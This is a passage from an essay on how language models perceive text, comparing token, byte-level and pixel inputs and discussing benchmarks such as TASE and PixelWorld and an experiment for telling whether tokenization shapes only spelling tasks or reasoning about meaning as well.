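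A model that reads bytes always receives the letter r as 114, so the three r's in "strawberry" are present in its input. It could compare a word it had never seen in training with another, letter by letter, without having memorized anything about either. It would still have to learn, as children do, that a capital R, which is 82, is the same letter.

A byte-level model would not see what letters look like. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) notes that people recognize words as visual objects, with shapes and layouts, and that this helps them cope with typos, distorted fonts and different scripts. The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look the same to a reader, but the first is encoded as byte 97 and the second as bytes 208 and 176. A byte-level model would treat them as being as different as any other two letters.

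A model that reads bytes would receive the Chinese character 罐 (jar) as 231, 189 and 144, which would give it no way to count the strokes. Haslett found that characters starting with the same two bytes share a radical about 84% of the time, compared with about 2% for random pairs, so bytes would give the model a useful but imperfect clue to meaning. They don't show the parts of a character that hint at its sound, such as the "mouth" component in 加 (add), which people included because the words for "mouth" and "add" once sounded alike. The model could also still wrongly link "camel" and "tailbone", because those characters share their first two bytes as well as a token.

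The model would also keep some limits unrelated to its input. People who read a longer passage have more time to think about it. This model would still send a word and a whole page through the same number of layers before it began to answer, so it might miscount letters even if every letter was in its input.

Pictures of text are closer than tokens to what people see. *PixelWorld* tested models on text, tables and math problems turned into images. The models did about as well as with tokens on tasks that depended on understanding meaning, but noticeably worse on math and code, although step-by-step reasoning helped. More humanlike input didn't improve performance, at least in models trained mostly on other kinds of input.

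Models divide images into pieces too. According to Long's post, Llama 3.2 Vision appears to use squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turn each into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Long calculated that the embedding has enough room for all 588 color values in a square, and so dropped a planned argument that this step discards fine detail. Long now suspects that the training is at fault, because it teaches models to recognize that a picture contains a tree but seldom requires them to distinguish one tree from another. If so, a model can overlook details that are present in its input.

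### A difference of degree that varies by task

Access to text may come in degrees, although both arguments treat it as something a model either has or lacks in the human way. A large model can easily recall the spelling of "strawberry" and roughly estimate the number of characters in a line, but it is less reliable at judging which unusual words rhyme. People also have better access to some features of language than to others. Most of the adults in Beijing who could read only characters had trouble removing a single sound from a word, though they understood speech well.

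Benchmark results from 2025 are uneven, as this view would predict. *TASE* (2025) tested models on tasks that involve small units of text. The best models came close to people at counting how often something occurs. But on a task that required reordering tokens under constraints, nearly every model scored close to zero, and the best, o3, scored 31.6%. Over the whole benchmark, people averaged 89.24% and o3 65.6%. Newer models would probably do better, but a single verdict on whether models can "see" text would have hidden the difference between these tasks.

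One objection is that recalling a letter is never the same as seeing it, however accurate the recall. For familiar words, this may make little practical difference. A good speller who hears "strawberry" can count its r's as accurately as someone reading it. The difference matters when there is nothing to recall. A reader can copy a word they have never seen. A model can too if the tokenizer splits the word into familiar pieces, but if the word is a single token that rarely appeared in training, the model may have no access to its letters. For such tokens, the claim of a difference in kind seems right, though they make up a small part of the vocabulary.

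Almost any result would also fit the view that the answer varies by task, so the view is more useful if it leads to predictions that could fail. For example, researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text, one with tokens and one with bytes, and give both the same practice with letters. If tokenization affects only the interface, the models should differ on spelling, rhyme and long numbers but agree on what words mean. If it shapes thought more generally, they should also differ in judgments such as which of five words is the odd one out. Belouadi and Eger compared two roughly similar models, ByT5 and mT5, but tested them on writing poetry rather than on judgments of this kind.
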